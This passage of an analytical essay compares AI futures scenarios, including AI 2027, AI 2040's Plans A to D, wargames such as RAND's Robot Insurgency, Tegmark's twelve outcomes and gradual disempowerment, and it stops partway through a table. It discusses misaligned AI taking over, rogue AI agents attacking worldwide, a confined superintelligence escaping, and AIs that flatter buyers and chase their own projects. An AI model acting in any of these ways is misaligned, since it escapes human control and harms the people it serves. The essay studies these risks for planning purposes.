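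This pattern matters because the later part of *AI 2027* depends much more on politics. A forecaster can extrapolate from past growth in computing power or revenue, but has no similar trend for predicting whether a president will take over a company or its board will agree to pause. So the first two years of the story are a good reason to take its technical premises seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust either ending.

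### AI 2040, a recommendation written as a story

In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second storyline, *AI 2040*. It recommends a policy called Plan A and forecasts what would follow if governments adopted it, though the group doesn't expect the story's central event to happen. Scott Alexander, who rewrote some of the text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* that America makes only good choices in the story, while everyone else behaves naturally, so other countries try to thwart America whenever they have a reason to.

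*What Is AI 2040?* (Hamamoto, 2026), a guide written for a Japanese consultancy, sets out the sequence of events. Without a deal, superintelligence would arrive around 2030. In 2029 the US proposes that it and China both slow down, and China accepts. The owners of large data centres declare their AI chips, and each country sends inspectors to the other. Companies stop training new models but can keep running existing ones. By the end of the year, each side is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1% of its AI computing power, and most of the world has joined the deal.

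Research restarts in 2030 on the condition that companies publish nearly all of it. Dozens of companies in many countries then catch up with the leaders, and outsiders can see what goals developers are giving each model. AI matches the top human experts in every field by 2035. The countries pause at that level until researchers can reliably align it, and in 2040 they carefully start advancing towards superintelligence again.

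The most unusual part of the plan is a mutual threat to destroy computing capacity. A slowdown creates a danger because countries keep building data centres while it lasts. In an interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo estimated that countries might have ten or even a hundred times as much computing power if the deal later collapsed. The new race would be much faster than the one they had avoided. Under Plan A, the US therefore puts its new data centres in Mongolia, where China could easily reach them, and China puts its own in Canada. If the deal fails, each side moves to seize the other's machines, and each owner destroys its own to prevent that.

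Shorter accompanying stories follow other courses the US could choose in 2029. In Plan B, the US merges its leading laboratories into one project and sabotages China's. The sabotage spreads from hacking to physical attacks, and by 2031 the president has to choose between handing power to AI and risking war. In Plan C, talks with China fail because the US won't admit Chinese inspectors. The leading company then gives up some of its lead by pausing to work on safety, but the pause ends when competitors catch up. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed. Plan C refers readers to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and Plan D refers them to the race ending, so the two works form one branching story.

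Plan S stops the development of more capable AI indefinitely. The authors think it might be better than Plan A, but they expect the agreement to collapse eventually. Alignment researchers would have learned less by then, because they would have had only the older models to study.

Hamamoto also reports estimates that Eli Lifland, one of the authors, made for each plan. Lifland assumed the plan was attempted in early 2029 and included poor implementations as well as good ones. C+ is a version of Plan C in which the government slows American companies by law.

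| Plan | Time from automated coding to AI capable of taking over | Chance of avoiding a takeover by misaligned AI | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: company-led slowdown | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
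| D: race | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

The last column gives the range of estimates from five of the six authors, all of whom consider Plan D the most likely. Hamamoto gives no separate figures for Plan S. The summary of Kokotajlo's interview puts Plan A's chance at 5–20%, perhaps because that figure also includes "something like it". Lifland has little confidence in his exact figures but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D.

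These estimates are more useful than Barnett and Scher's ratings because they allow for poor implementations of every plan. But the authors disagree a great deal. On somewhat looser assumptions, Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover in a full-speed race, while his co-author Ryan Greenblatt gives 55%. Someone who read only their story would not guess that they differ so much about the danger it is meant to avert.

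Critics have questioned both the economics and the politics. James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington, doubted that the economy could realistically grow by 50% in a single year, as it does in the story's 2032. A reader commenting on the group's announcement of *AI 2040* argued that the story was missing a branch about nationalisation. If voters fear AI and dislike the companies that make it, a candidate could promise to nationalise them, and America has legal powers and precedents for doing so. This objection seems to me more damaging, because Plan A depends on many private companies sharing the technology, whereas the case for a deal would be the same even if the economic figures were far too high.

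Within a month of publication, the authors changed their minds about the first step, suggesting that the US might do better to regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match those rules. Anyone can compare *AI 2027* with the news, but we may never learn whether the authors' other forecasts about Plan A were right. The predicted effects of a deal can be tested only if there is one, and the authors think there probably won't be.

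### Scenario scrutiny

The authors wrote their recommendation as a story partly to find its weaknesses. The AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* describes the method, which is to try to write a plausible story in which a policy makes the world better. Wherever the story stops being believable, the policy has a problem. Kokotajlo told Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that he was thinking mainly of ambitious plans for handling AI in general, and less of the text of particular bills.

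The writer of a detailed storyline keeps asking what happens next. For example, many American strategies aim to reach AGI before China. The essayist Gwern asked what the US would then do with a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, sell China a licence, or enjoy rapid growth until China caught up. These are very different policies, and strategists who don't choose between them can't explain why the lead is worth having.

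Asking the same question exposes weak analogies. One is the argument that retraining is a sensible response to AI because many people who lost their jobs to earlier automation found new kinds of work. If an AI could do all office work, office workers might retrain as electricians, but millions of others would be doing the same, and AI researchers would be working on robots that could replace electricians. The writer of the story has to show how long the new jobs would last and whether there would be enough of them.

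A second test is whether each actor is following its incentives. The AI Futures Project describes this as checking whether the world is "in equilibrium", meaning that everyone has already taken the actions that serve them best, given what everyone else is doing. Stories about treaties often fail this test because countries that were racing a month earlier sign the agreement, and then nobody looks for a way around it.

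One reader objected that this test assumes leaders calculate, and gave Donald Trump's tariffs as an example of policy driven by whim. The essay allows actors to misjudge their interests or fail to coordinate, as long as the writer explains why. I think the objection still partly holds, because a writer who asks only what would benefit "China" or "the US" may miss a president who cares more about an insult or an election.

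The best evidence that writing a detailed storyline helps test a plan is that drafting *AI 2040* changed the plan it describes. The original plan was for the US and China to pause before either had an AI better than the best human programmers. While drafting, the authors realised that each country would need a way to check that the other had stopped, and that much of the necessary technology did not exist. By that point in the story, it was too late to start inventing it, so they added a crash programme for verification in an earlier year, modelled on the American effort to develop Covid vaccines. A list of recommendations could have included both the pause and the technology without revealing that work on the technology had to begin years before the pause. The authors also moved verification research up their list of real-world priorities.

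Scenario scrutiny works better for ambitious plans than for modest ones. The essay gives the example of a law making AI companies liable for harm. In *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain is unsure of Agent-4 and DeepCent is two months behind, the threat of a lawsuit would not determine what OpenBrain does. But the law might still prevent many ordinary harms. For modest policies like this, the essay suggests writing a story in which the policy does make a difference, then asking how far the story departs from what its writer would normally expect.

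A plan should be able to pass this test, because governments have little reason to attempt it if even its supporters can't describe a believable way for it to work. The paper compares a successful story to a builder's blueprint, which a client should demand from every bidder but which isn't enough to win the contract. The supporters chose the future in which their plan succeeded, and describing that future in detail can make it seem more likely than it is. The plan may fail if alignment is harder than they assumed, or if AGI comes late enough for China to build its own chip industry.

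Plan A's threat to destroy computing capacity shows why critics should ask such questions too. The threat works if each owner can wreck its machines before the other side captures them. Suppose Chinese troops seize the American data centres in Mongolia overnight, before anyone gives the order. China would then have both its own computing power and America's. The authors may have a good answer, such as machines that disable themselves, but a story in which the threat works gives readers no reason to ask for one.

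### Letting other people make the choices

Even careful storyline writers choose every actor's moves themselves. When China accepts a deal in *AI 2040*, it does so for reasons the writers could think of. In a tabletop exercise, each player pursues one actor's goals and has to respond to moves someone else chose. This makes it harder for a rival to cooperate just because the plot requires it.

The AI Futures Project has run its own exercise more than 30 times, according to its *About Us* page. Each run takes four hours and has 8 to 14 players. Players have included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as congressional staff and journalists. The game begins in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* storyline, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer and China has stolen a copy. The designers chose that moment because it was the last point in their story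 that felt anything like a robust prediction.

Most games end with someone building superintelligence. Sometimes governments fail to act and the leading company gains the power. The AI follows human intentions in some games but not in others. Every game includes cyberattacks. China invades Taiwan in some games, and a few escalate into a third world war.

The variety of outcomes is informative because it shows how differently events can go from the same starting point. Superintelligence also arrives often, but this is much less informative because the players start with an AI that can already speed up its own development and with two countries racing to use it. The games also helped shape *AI 2027* and now begin from its scenario, so treating them as separate evidence for the story would count some of the same assumptions twice.

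Intelligence Rising, an older game with a wider range of roles, began as a free-form exercise in 2018 and became more structured in 2019. Players represent the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu, all of which are trying to develop radically transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues describe what facilitators learned from 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024).

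Some patterns recurred across games. Players often negotiated international agreements and then struggled to maintain them. Cybersecurity mattered a great deal, since stealing a rival's work can be quicker than doing the research. Unexpected crises changed the course of games. Good outcomes nearly always required cooperation between players who had strong reasons to compete. The facilitators also concluded that AI could destabilise societies well before it became radically transformative, and that a few actors had most of the power to steer it, partly because leading models need so much computing.

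These patterns don't give the odds of real events. If agreements collapsed in 30 of the 43 games, that would not mean a real treaty had a 70% chance of failing. The rules determine how easily players can cheat and how much they gain by it, and the facilitators decide the outcomes of many moves. People who signed up to play a game about AI may also think about AI very differently from a president or a general secretary. The people who drew the lessons had also run the games, so they may have most readily noticed the patterns they already expected. I would trust the finding that agreements are fragile more if a team with different rules had reached it independently.

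RAND's exercises focus on a single crisis meeting. Players act as the most senior committee of America's National Security Council and must recommend a response to the president. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 runs using nine scenarios, totaling more than 1,400 player hours. At two hours a run, that is about 13 people per game. RAND has since held hundreds of games, according to its page on the "Day After" AGI Games.

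In one scenario, Robot Insurgency, rogue AI agents launch a worldwide cyberattack. The players assess what it means for national security, discuss what the government could do, and agree on advice. RAND's *Infinite Potential* draws on four runs of this scenario, too few to be confident of seeing even fairly common outcomes. If a particular mistake had a one-in-five chance of happening in each game, four games would miss it about 41% of the time. More runs would reduce that problem, but a two-hour game would still differ from a real emergency, when officials have staff, classified information and much more to lose.

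RAND mainly wants to find out what a government would need in a crisis, and a small number of games can help with that. If players want to disconnect thousands of infected machines from the internet and nobody in the room knows who has the authority to order it, officials can look up the answer afterward. If no one has that authority, they have found a gap worth fixing, however unlikely the attack in the game is.

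## What worlds after superintelligence have been described?

Most storylines and games stop soon after somebody builds superintelligence. Other writers start there and ask what kind of world might follow and last. They usually describe a lasting arrangement of the world, called an end state, without the path to it. A path is a sequence of events and decisions, such as the deal, the inspections and the long pause in *AI 2040*. An end state can help people decide what they want, but a planner also needs to know how the world would get there and whether it would stay that way.

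### Tegmark's twelve outcomes

The best-known list comes from *Life 3.0* (2017) by Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technology. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), written for the institute, summarises the book's twelve outcomes, some of which include "uploads", or human minds copied into computers. We can sort the outcomes by whether humans survive, who is in control, and whether people are free, although some of the answers are debatable.

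| Outcome | What the world is like | Do humans survive? | Who holds control? | Are humans free? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist under property rights | Yes | No single ruler, but AIs are the strongest | Yes, while their rights hold |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI runs society by strict rules, which most people welcome | Yes | AI | Only within its rules |
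| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads share a world without property and with a guaranteed income | Yes | Humans | Yes |
| Gatekeeper | An AI prevents any other superintelligence and otherwise interferes as little as it can | Yes | Humans, except over AI | Mostly |
| Protector god | A hidden AI makes people happier and lets them feel in charge | Yes | AI | They feel free |
| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use what it invents | Yes | Whoever controls the AI | Depends on the controllers |
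| Conquerors | An AI gets rid of humanity | No | AI | – |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans, who see them as worthy heirs | No | AI | – |
| Zookeeper | An AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals | Some do | AI | No |
| 1984 | A human surveillance state bans some AI research | Yes | The state | No |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to life before modern technology | Yes | Humans | Depends on who enforces it |
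| Self-destruction | Humans wipe themselves out before building superintelligence | No | Nobody | – |

Humans survive in nine of Tegmark's twelve outcomes, but in three of those nine an AI rules them. Human control doesn't guarantee freedom either, because in 1984 and Enslaved god the humans in control may be a few officials or company directors with complete power over everyone else. A government's promise to keep AI under human control therefore excludes several of the outcomes but is still compatible with tyranny.

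### Can a planner use an end state?

Tegmark called the chapter "The Next 10,000 Years", a period about twice as long as recorded history. An arrangement needs something to keep it stable for that long. To use an end state as a scenario, a planner has to know what keeps it stable, what would end it, and which earlier decision leads to it.

In Libertarian utopia, property rights keep the peace between people and far more capable machines. The description doesn't explain why the AIs would keep respecting human property. Property rights work today because courts and police enforce them and nobody is strong enough to ignore everyone else, but superintelligences would be strong enough. Even without breaking the law, they could buy up land until people had nowhere affordable to live. An early decision that leads to this world is easier to identify, because legislatures would have to let AIs own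 property.

The enslaved god scenario requires the AI to stay confined for as long as it exists. For confinement to have an even chance of lasting 10,000 years, the annual risk of escape could be no more than about 1 in 14,000. A coup or an election could also change who controls the AI without any escape, and Conn notes that its inventions could serve good or bad ends depending on who controls it. The decision that leads to this scenario is the hardest part to identify, because one careful developer can choose to confine its own system, but every other developer must do the same or be stopped.

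A path to Tegmark's 1984 scenario is much easier to describe. Countries could agree to ban dangerous AI research, and the monitoring that enforces the ban could then grow into general surveillance. Barnett and Scher accept some risk of a lasting bad regime even in the halt they favour. Such a regime could end if a country left the agreement, a secret laboratory succeeded or the state collapsed. But Tegmark's outcome is worldwide and permanent, so the path also needs a reason why no government ever defects.

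Other outcomes have similar gaps. Nothing in Egalitarian utopia stops an ambitious group from building a superintelligence. In Zookeeper, Tegmark suggests that the AI might keep people as a curiosity that takes few resources to keep, much as we keep pandas, but its interest might not last 10,000 years. In Benevolent dictator and Protector god, the AI could presumably defend its own position, but somebody must first have known how to give it kind intentions, which the descriptions assume. Conquerors and Self-destruction are stable because extinction is permanent, but a planner who wants to prevent them needs to know which decisions cause them. The list of twelve works well for Tegmark's main purpose, which was to help readers work out which future they want.

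Another objection is that such scenarios describe societies as unchanging. Even if people lived like comfortable retirees, the AIs around them could go on trading, forming alliances and starting new societies, and some people might enhance their own minds to join in. Rules that worked at first might not last many generations. This objection is strongest against worlds with many independent actors, such as Libertarian utopia. It is weaker against Gatekeeper, where one AI exists to prevent the most important kind of change and is powerful enough to do so.

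### One dominant power or many

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Nick Bostrom asks what determines whether one power comes to dominate the world. He calls a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level a singleton. The agency could be an AI, a dictatorship or a democratic world government, so a singleton may be good or terrible. In a multipolar outcome, several powers compete.

Bostrom's argument compares how long takeoff lasts with how far ahead the leading project is. If the leader is six months ahead and takeoff lasts one month, the leader has superintelligence before its rival has started. If takeoff lasts five years, the rival starts when the leader is only a tenth of the way through, and several projects will probably develop side by side. The leader must also choose to use its advantage to take over the world. The United States did not do so when it was the only country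 with nuclear weapons, from 1945 to 1949. Bostrom thought an AI might hesitate less than a government, partly because it would have fewer internal disagreements.

During a fast takeoff, though, a lead of a few months can become a large gap in ability. In *AI 2027*, DeepCent is two months behind when Agent-4 makes OpenBrain's research about fifty times faster. At that speed, two months of work equals 100 months of ordinary research, or more than eight years. Theft and publication narrow the gap, as does the shared research in *AI 2040*.

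Bostrom's division fills one gap in Tegmark's list by identifying decisions that push the world toward one outcome or the other, such as whether to share research. It also suggests that a singleton would last longer, because it can stop rivals from appearing, whereas competing powers may later merge, sign a binding treaty or fight until one is left. Planners who expect many powers at first should still consider whether that situation would last.

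### A whole society from one assumption

The economist Robin Hanson tried to work out one many-power world in detail in *The Age of Em* (2016). He assumed that scientists would learn to copy human brains into computers before anyone built human-level AI another way, and he applied ordinary economics and social science to the copies, which he called "ems".

Most of the society follows from firms' ability to copy workers. If an em earns more than it costs to run, somebody will make another, until wages fall to roughly the cost of the computer and its power. Employers prefer to copy the best workers, so most ems descend from a few hundred unusually productive people. Many run about a thousand times faster than a human brain. A one-day wait for a delivery would feel to them like nearly three years, so ems crowd together in dense cities. The economy doubles every month or so. Biological humans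 can't compete for jobs, and they live on investments if they have any.

Because Hanson shows his reasoning, a reader can change an assumption and see what else changes. If governments limit copying, for example, wages need not fall as far. He also expects the era to last only one or two calendar years before something else replaces it, though that would be a very long time for minds living a thousand times faster.

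The starting assumption now looks wrong, because machine learning has produced very capable AI while emulating a human brain remains far off. But the argument about wages applies to any worker that firms can copy cheaply and without limit, including an AI program. Even if no AI ever tries to take over, this raises the question of what happens to people when their work is no longer worth paying for.

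### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose their influence over the world through many small and individually sensible decisions. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve human interests fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human work and thought.
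3. If AI replaces that work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike is no threat to a company without workers.
4. These systems already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. A company can use its profits to influence laws, and the new laws can increase its profits.
6. If the systems drift away from human interests together, people can end up unable to command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

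The second step matters most, because people rarely notice how much they are needed. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of the economy, and pay for work has stayed near 60% of it for over a century. Businesses need customers, most of whom have money because somebody needs their labour. Governments also need people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials who can refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI profits to one that is funded by oil revenue and can ignore its citizens.

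The argument about culture is that ideologies that ruin their own communities have usually died out with them. If AIs can write, spread and act on ideas without people, this protection weakens, and an ideology hostile to humans could last much longer.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that when the state rescues people from a failing economy, the burden shifts to the political system. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income. This would replace lost wages, but citizens would then depend on a government that no longer depends on them. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) includes a flowchart of the same scenario, running from capable AI to widespread use, lost jobs and finally people who cannot afford to live. An income for everyone would prevent the last step, but it would not solve the political problem.

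Human disempowerment can be relative or absolute. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but decide less and less of what happens. Suppose people control all spending at first, and the amount they control doubles over twenty years while the whole economy doubles every five. They would be twice as rich but would control only an eighth of the economy. In absolute disempowerment, AIs outbid people for land and energy, and even necessities become too expensive. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice because growth figures and living standards would both look excellent.

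### Would everyone lose power, or nearly everyone?

Tom Davidson, who studies how AI could concentrate power, replied to the paper in rough notes titled *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that people may stop earning wages, but points out that some will still own companies, land and machines. If AIs own nothing, all income goes to human owners. If AIs earn wages, competition from new copies may push those wages down to the cost of computing, much as in Hanson's world, and leave them little to save. Governments could also tax what AIs earn.

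But ownership is very unequal, so Davidson expects this to concentrate power in a small group. He doubts that this group would lose power too, because its members would have honest and highly capable AI advisers to warn them, and the group would be small enough to agree on a response. He guesses that a world where alignment is solved but all humans still lose power is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

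Part of the dispute is about what "aligned" means. Every AI in a company could follow its instructions faithfully while the company served nobody's interests well. Legal ownership can also outlast real control. Britain's tax authority collects money in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide how to spend it. This example is weaker evidence for a gradual loss of control than it seems, because English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution.

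Davidson also tried to write the most convincing version of the scenario he was criticising. In his version, about twenty leading AI companies compete, and buyers choose AIs that flatter them over those that warn them. People come to think it is fine for AIs to spend resources on pointless projects of their own. Those who disagree use AI less, start fewer companies and slowly lose ground. He found the result more persuasive than he had expected, though it requires AIs that are somewhat misaligned without actively seeking power.

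Both sides therefore take seriously a future in which most people lose their economic and political power, and they disagree mainly about whether a small elite would lose it too. Although that difference matters little to most citizens, it matters a great deal to a government deciding whether to put AI under the control of a few trusted institutions, because an elite that keeps its power may itself be the danger.

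Davidson also suggests postponing some of the work, because a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond. This assumes that people keep the power to respond, but the scenario describes them losing it. Kulveit and colleagues also expect people and firms to stop investing in human skills even before AI can replace those skills. Davidson's other challenge is harder to dismiss. He argues that handing decisions to AI is not bad in itself, since an aligned AI might govern better than people do. *AI 2040* ends with a deliberate handover of this kind.

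In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects on sociological grounds that such scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict and organised resistance. People also respond to what they expect. If customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money, and the bank fails even if it was sound. In the same way, fear of mass unemployment could bring strikes, bans or new political parties before many jobs have gone. Jedlička uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by the expected approach of superintelligence, and argues that it could make the path branch or reverse.

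Kulveit and colleagues discuss resistance to gradual disempowerment, but mostly as something that competition weakens over time. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect more resistance than they do, though not to expect it to succeed. A frightened public might win better laws, or it might welcome the surveillance state of Tegmark's "1984" scenario. Gradual disempowerment is easier to plan for than most end states because it is described along with the steps leading to it, so planners can see where the public's reaction could change the course of events.

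### What would a good outcome look like?

Good futures have received much less attention. The organiser of a 2025 workshop on life after AGI wrote in *Summary of our workshop on post-AGI outcomes* that nobody had yet proposed an especially plausible course that respected human interests, and that the best plan still seemed to be "ask AI what to do and hope property rights hold". That plan would rely heavily on property rights holding, which is the weakest part of Libertarian utopia.

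A 2026 survey, *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, sorts existing proposals into five overlapping groups. In the first, AI creates so much wealth that fighting over shares isn't worth the risk, and AI representatives make deals easy to negotiate. This works for people who become satisfied as they get richer, but not for those who want the highest status, since only one person can be first, or for those whose wants have no limit.

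In the second group, liberal pluralism, communities live by their own values. Everyone has the right to leave, and no one may trap others in a supposed utopia. Somebody has to enforce that right, even against a community with its own superintelligence, so the enforcer must be stronger than every community. Because nobody can leave the enforcer's jurisdiction, preventing domination would still depend on the enforcer not abusing its power.

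The remaining three groups differ in who decides the future. In waypoint futures, people put off permanent choices until they understand more. In a "cosmic bargain", humanity accepts a limited share of the universe in return for survival, although it's unclear why a superintelligence would need to offer one. If people understood it well enough to trust its promise, they could probably have built an aligned AI instead. Under preference extrapolation, AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer, but it would be very hard to check its answer.

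*Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* distinguishes destinations, which specify how the future should be arranged, from generators, which set conditions and let people produce whatever future they choose. For example, a cosmic bargain is a destination, while liberal pluralism is a generator. A generator is safer when people may be wrong about what is good, and it partly answers the objection that visions are static.

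Neither kind usually explains how to reach the world it describes, and the survey's main criticism is that positive visions lack this "theory of transition". For example, abundance might make conflict pointless once it arrives, but rivals who see it coming have a reason to grab what they can first. The most dangerous period could therefore be just before the vision is realized.

### Aiming for a place to choose from

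In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a waypoint he calls viatopia, at which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to education for a teenager who doesn't yet know what to do in life but can keep options open.

MacAskill contrasts this with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal society and aim for it, but past utopias tend to look horrible to later generations. "Protopians" fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which he thinks won't be enough when many huge problems arrive together and people must decide, for instance, whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to improve security. His provisional list of useful conditions includes material abundance, a very low risk of catastrophe, the ability to avoid war, and ways for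 better arguments to win over time.

MacAskill wants to keep many futures possible, but also wants institutions that are hard to overturn. Those aims can conflict, because an institution strong enough to prevent permanent mistakes may itself become permanent. Somebody also has to decide when people have reflected enough. Making the world safe enough for reflection may also require large, irreversible decisions about global government or the use of AI, which the reflection was supposed to inform. A constitution that is hard but not impossible to amend might be the best available compromise.

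In August 2025, the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes beneficial technology, published *Two new AI futures mapped out*. It introduces two pathways to 2035, with timelines and the conditions each would need. The institute offers them as starting points for criticism, not as predictions or endorsements.

The first pathway relies on tool AI. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, defines this as AI that people can control and use, rather than an uncontrollable rival or replacement. He argues it could provide almost everything people want from AGI. In the Foresight pathway, public funds own part of the AI infrastructure and pay dividends to citizens. This would spread the ownership that Davidson expects to become concentrated, though citizens would still rely on a government to keep paying them.

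The second pathway develops an idea from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, defines it as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration", which means speeding up technology in general, but especially the technologies that help people defend themselves. The pathway includes local solar and battery systems that sell electricity in normal times and disconnect from the grid when it fails. One drawback is that rich communities can afford backup systems that poorer ones can't.

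Foresight Institute interviewed experts for both pathways and worked with the forecasting platform Metaculus to turn key milestones into questions with checkable answers. Nobody can do that for Protector god, whose inhabitants may not even know that the AI exists. But tool AI has the same weakness as several of Tegmark's outcomes, because every capable developer would need a reason to leave out the autonomy that customers and armies would pay for. An enforceable ban would give them a reason, and so might liability laws that make autonomous systems too expensive to sell.

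Nearly all the experts interviewed for the tool-AI pathway preferred such a future, at least for the near term. In discussion after its publication, a project member explained that most saw it as an interim stage in which society could adapt and prepare before anyone built AGI. The pathway therefore also needs a way to decide when the world is ready to move beyond tool AI.

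## Where do the scenarios disagree, and which assumptions cause it?

Some differences between scenarios come from disagreements about facts, such as how much AI can speed up its own development. Others come from the writers' different purposes, and no evidence could settle those.

| Scenarios | Time covered | What varies | Government action | Probabilities | Continues past superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
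| British set (2026) | To 2030, with a brief outlook to 2040 | Six factors, from capability to global cooperation | British policy left out; other governments' actions vary | None | Only in Take-Off's brief outlook |
| CFG | Mid-2025 to between 2028 and 2032 | Nine yes-or-no factors | Varies, and decides some endings | None | Briefly, mainly in Take-off |
| Barnett and Scher | No fixed dates; a halt could last decades | Governments' strategies | The main thing that varies | None, but dangers rated low to high | Only as dangers to avoid |
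| *AI 2027* | 2025 to 2027 in detail, then two endings | Whether the leading company keeps using Agent-4 | Part of the forecast | None for the endings; the authors' dates for AGI appear separately | Yes |
| *AI 2040* | To 2040, with the main choice in 2029 | American strategy | The main thing that varies; the authors recommend one course | Individual authors' estimates for each plan | Hardly; the main story ends about when it arrives |
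| Tegmark | Up to 10,000 years | Who survives and who is in control | Part of some outcomes, without the decisions that led there | None | Yes, and most outcomes start there |

### Different purposes

The British scenarios leave out British policy so that departments can test their own, whereas *AI 2040* consists largely of policy. The AI Futures Project announced it as "a recommendation, not a prediction", so the two are not rival predictions. *AI 2040* has superintelligence arriving in 2030 if there is no deal, so its title does not mean that the group has moved its forecast back by thirteen years since *AI 2027*.

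A fair comparison has to leave out the deal in *AI 2040*. Without it, the scenario is close to Britain's Take-Off. The AI Futures Project treats that future as roughly what happens by default, while the Government Office for Science includes it as one of five scenarios. Even this may not be a disagreement, because the Office doesn't estimate how likely each scenario is.

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG) considered giving likelihoods for its scenarios but decided against it, so that readers would think about each future and the decisions leading to it. That is sensible for a workshop, but it leaves readers to estimate the odds themselves, and they may wrongly infer them from the number of scenarios. For example, two of Britain's five scenarios involve slow progress, but that doesn't mean slow progress has a 40% chance.

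The Government Office for Science also recommends an exercise called backcasting, in which officials choose the future they want and work backwards to the steps that would produce it. *AI 2040* is much more like the result of that exercise than like any of the five British scenarios. A department could take a policy from *AI 2040* and test it in each of those scenarios.

### Disputes about the technology

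Sarma and colleagues trace much of the disagreement about AGI timelines to three questions: whether current methods can reach AGI, how quickly capable AI would spread through the economy, and how fast takeoff would be.

People who think current methods are enough to reach transformative AI point to scaling laws, which describe how AI improves predictably as developers add computing power and data. Sceptics such as the AI researcher Yann LeCun argue that language models lack an adequate understanding of the world and the ability to plan, so making them bigger won't be enough. In a stronger version of this view, such models couldn't invent the methods that would replace them, so people would have to.

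The Centre for Future Generations' Plateau and Take-off scenarios differ in how fast computing power grows and, more importantly, in how much developers gain from it. The computing power behind the largest training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in Plateau and 3.5-fold in Take-off. In Plateau, developers run out of good data, and extra computing power achieves little. In Take-off, AI's existing abilities are enough for it to start improving its own training.

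Plateau's assumptions already look weaker than they did in 2025, because AI can now complete much longer software tasks. Progress could still be slower on work that a computer can't easily check. If current methods fell short, Britain's two slow scenarios and CFG's Plateau would become better guides, and superintelligence, the concern of both *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, would not arrive around 2030. Tegmark's list would hardly change, because it has no dates. In its outlook for Slow Burn, the Government Office for Science warns that a later breakthrough could still catch institutions off guard.

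How fast AI appears to spread depends partly on what is measured. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of launch, and more capable AI might be able to adapt itself to each workplace. But electricity took decades to produce measurable gains in productivity, and signing up for a chatbot is much easier than reorganising a hospital around one. Sarma and colleagues also cite a trial by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, in which experienced software developers took 19% longer when they used AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools dated from early 2025, so the trial is weak evidence about current AI, but it is a good reason not to rely on users' impressions.

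The speed of adoption strongly affects jobs and taxes, and it is one of the main differences between Britain's Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios. It would also affect how soon people could lose influence in the way Kulveit and colleagues describe. It matters less in *AI 2027*, because the crucial events happen inside one company.

The clearest numerical disagreement is over the speed of takeoff. In the Centre for Future Generations' (CFG) Take-off scenario, AI agents have tripled the pace of research at the leading companies by late 2027. In *AI 2027*, an AI system called Agent-4 speeds up research about fiftyfold that same year. A year's worth of earlier progress would take four months at CFG's pace and about a week at Agent-4's. Limited computing power is one reason for CFG's lower figure. In mid-2026 of its scenario, AI doubles the speed at which companies improve their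 algorithms, but overall innovation rises only 1.5-fold because they don't have enough computing power to run all the experiments they want.

Sarma and colleagues describe three views on how quickly AI could advance as it automates AI research. Some people expect a gradual takeoff, in which AI speeds up research slightly, then modestly, then dramatically, which would give people time to notice and respond. Others expect a rapid takeoff and think automated research could compress years of progress into months or weeks, perhaps before outsiders know it is happening. A third group expects persistent bottlenecks, so that a decade or more might separate AI that can do all AI research from superintelligence.

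If the bottleneck view is right, the crisis in *AI 2027* mostly disappears, because OpenBrain could stop using Agent-4 for a month without a rival making years of progress in that time. Britain's Take-Off would become more like Transformation Economy, in which AI does much of the research but with diminishing returns. CFG's Take-off would also lose the step that leaves its researchers unable to understand their own results.

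### Four types of expert

Sarma and colleagues combine answers to the three questions into types of expert, dividing one type in two.

| Type | Are current methods enough? | How fast does AI spread? | How fast is takeoff? | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
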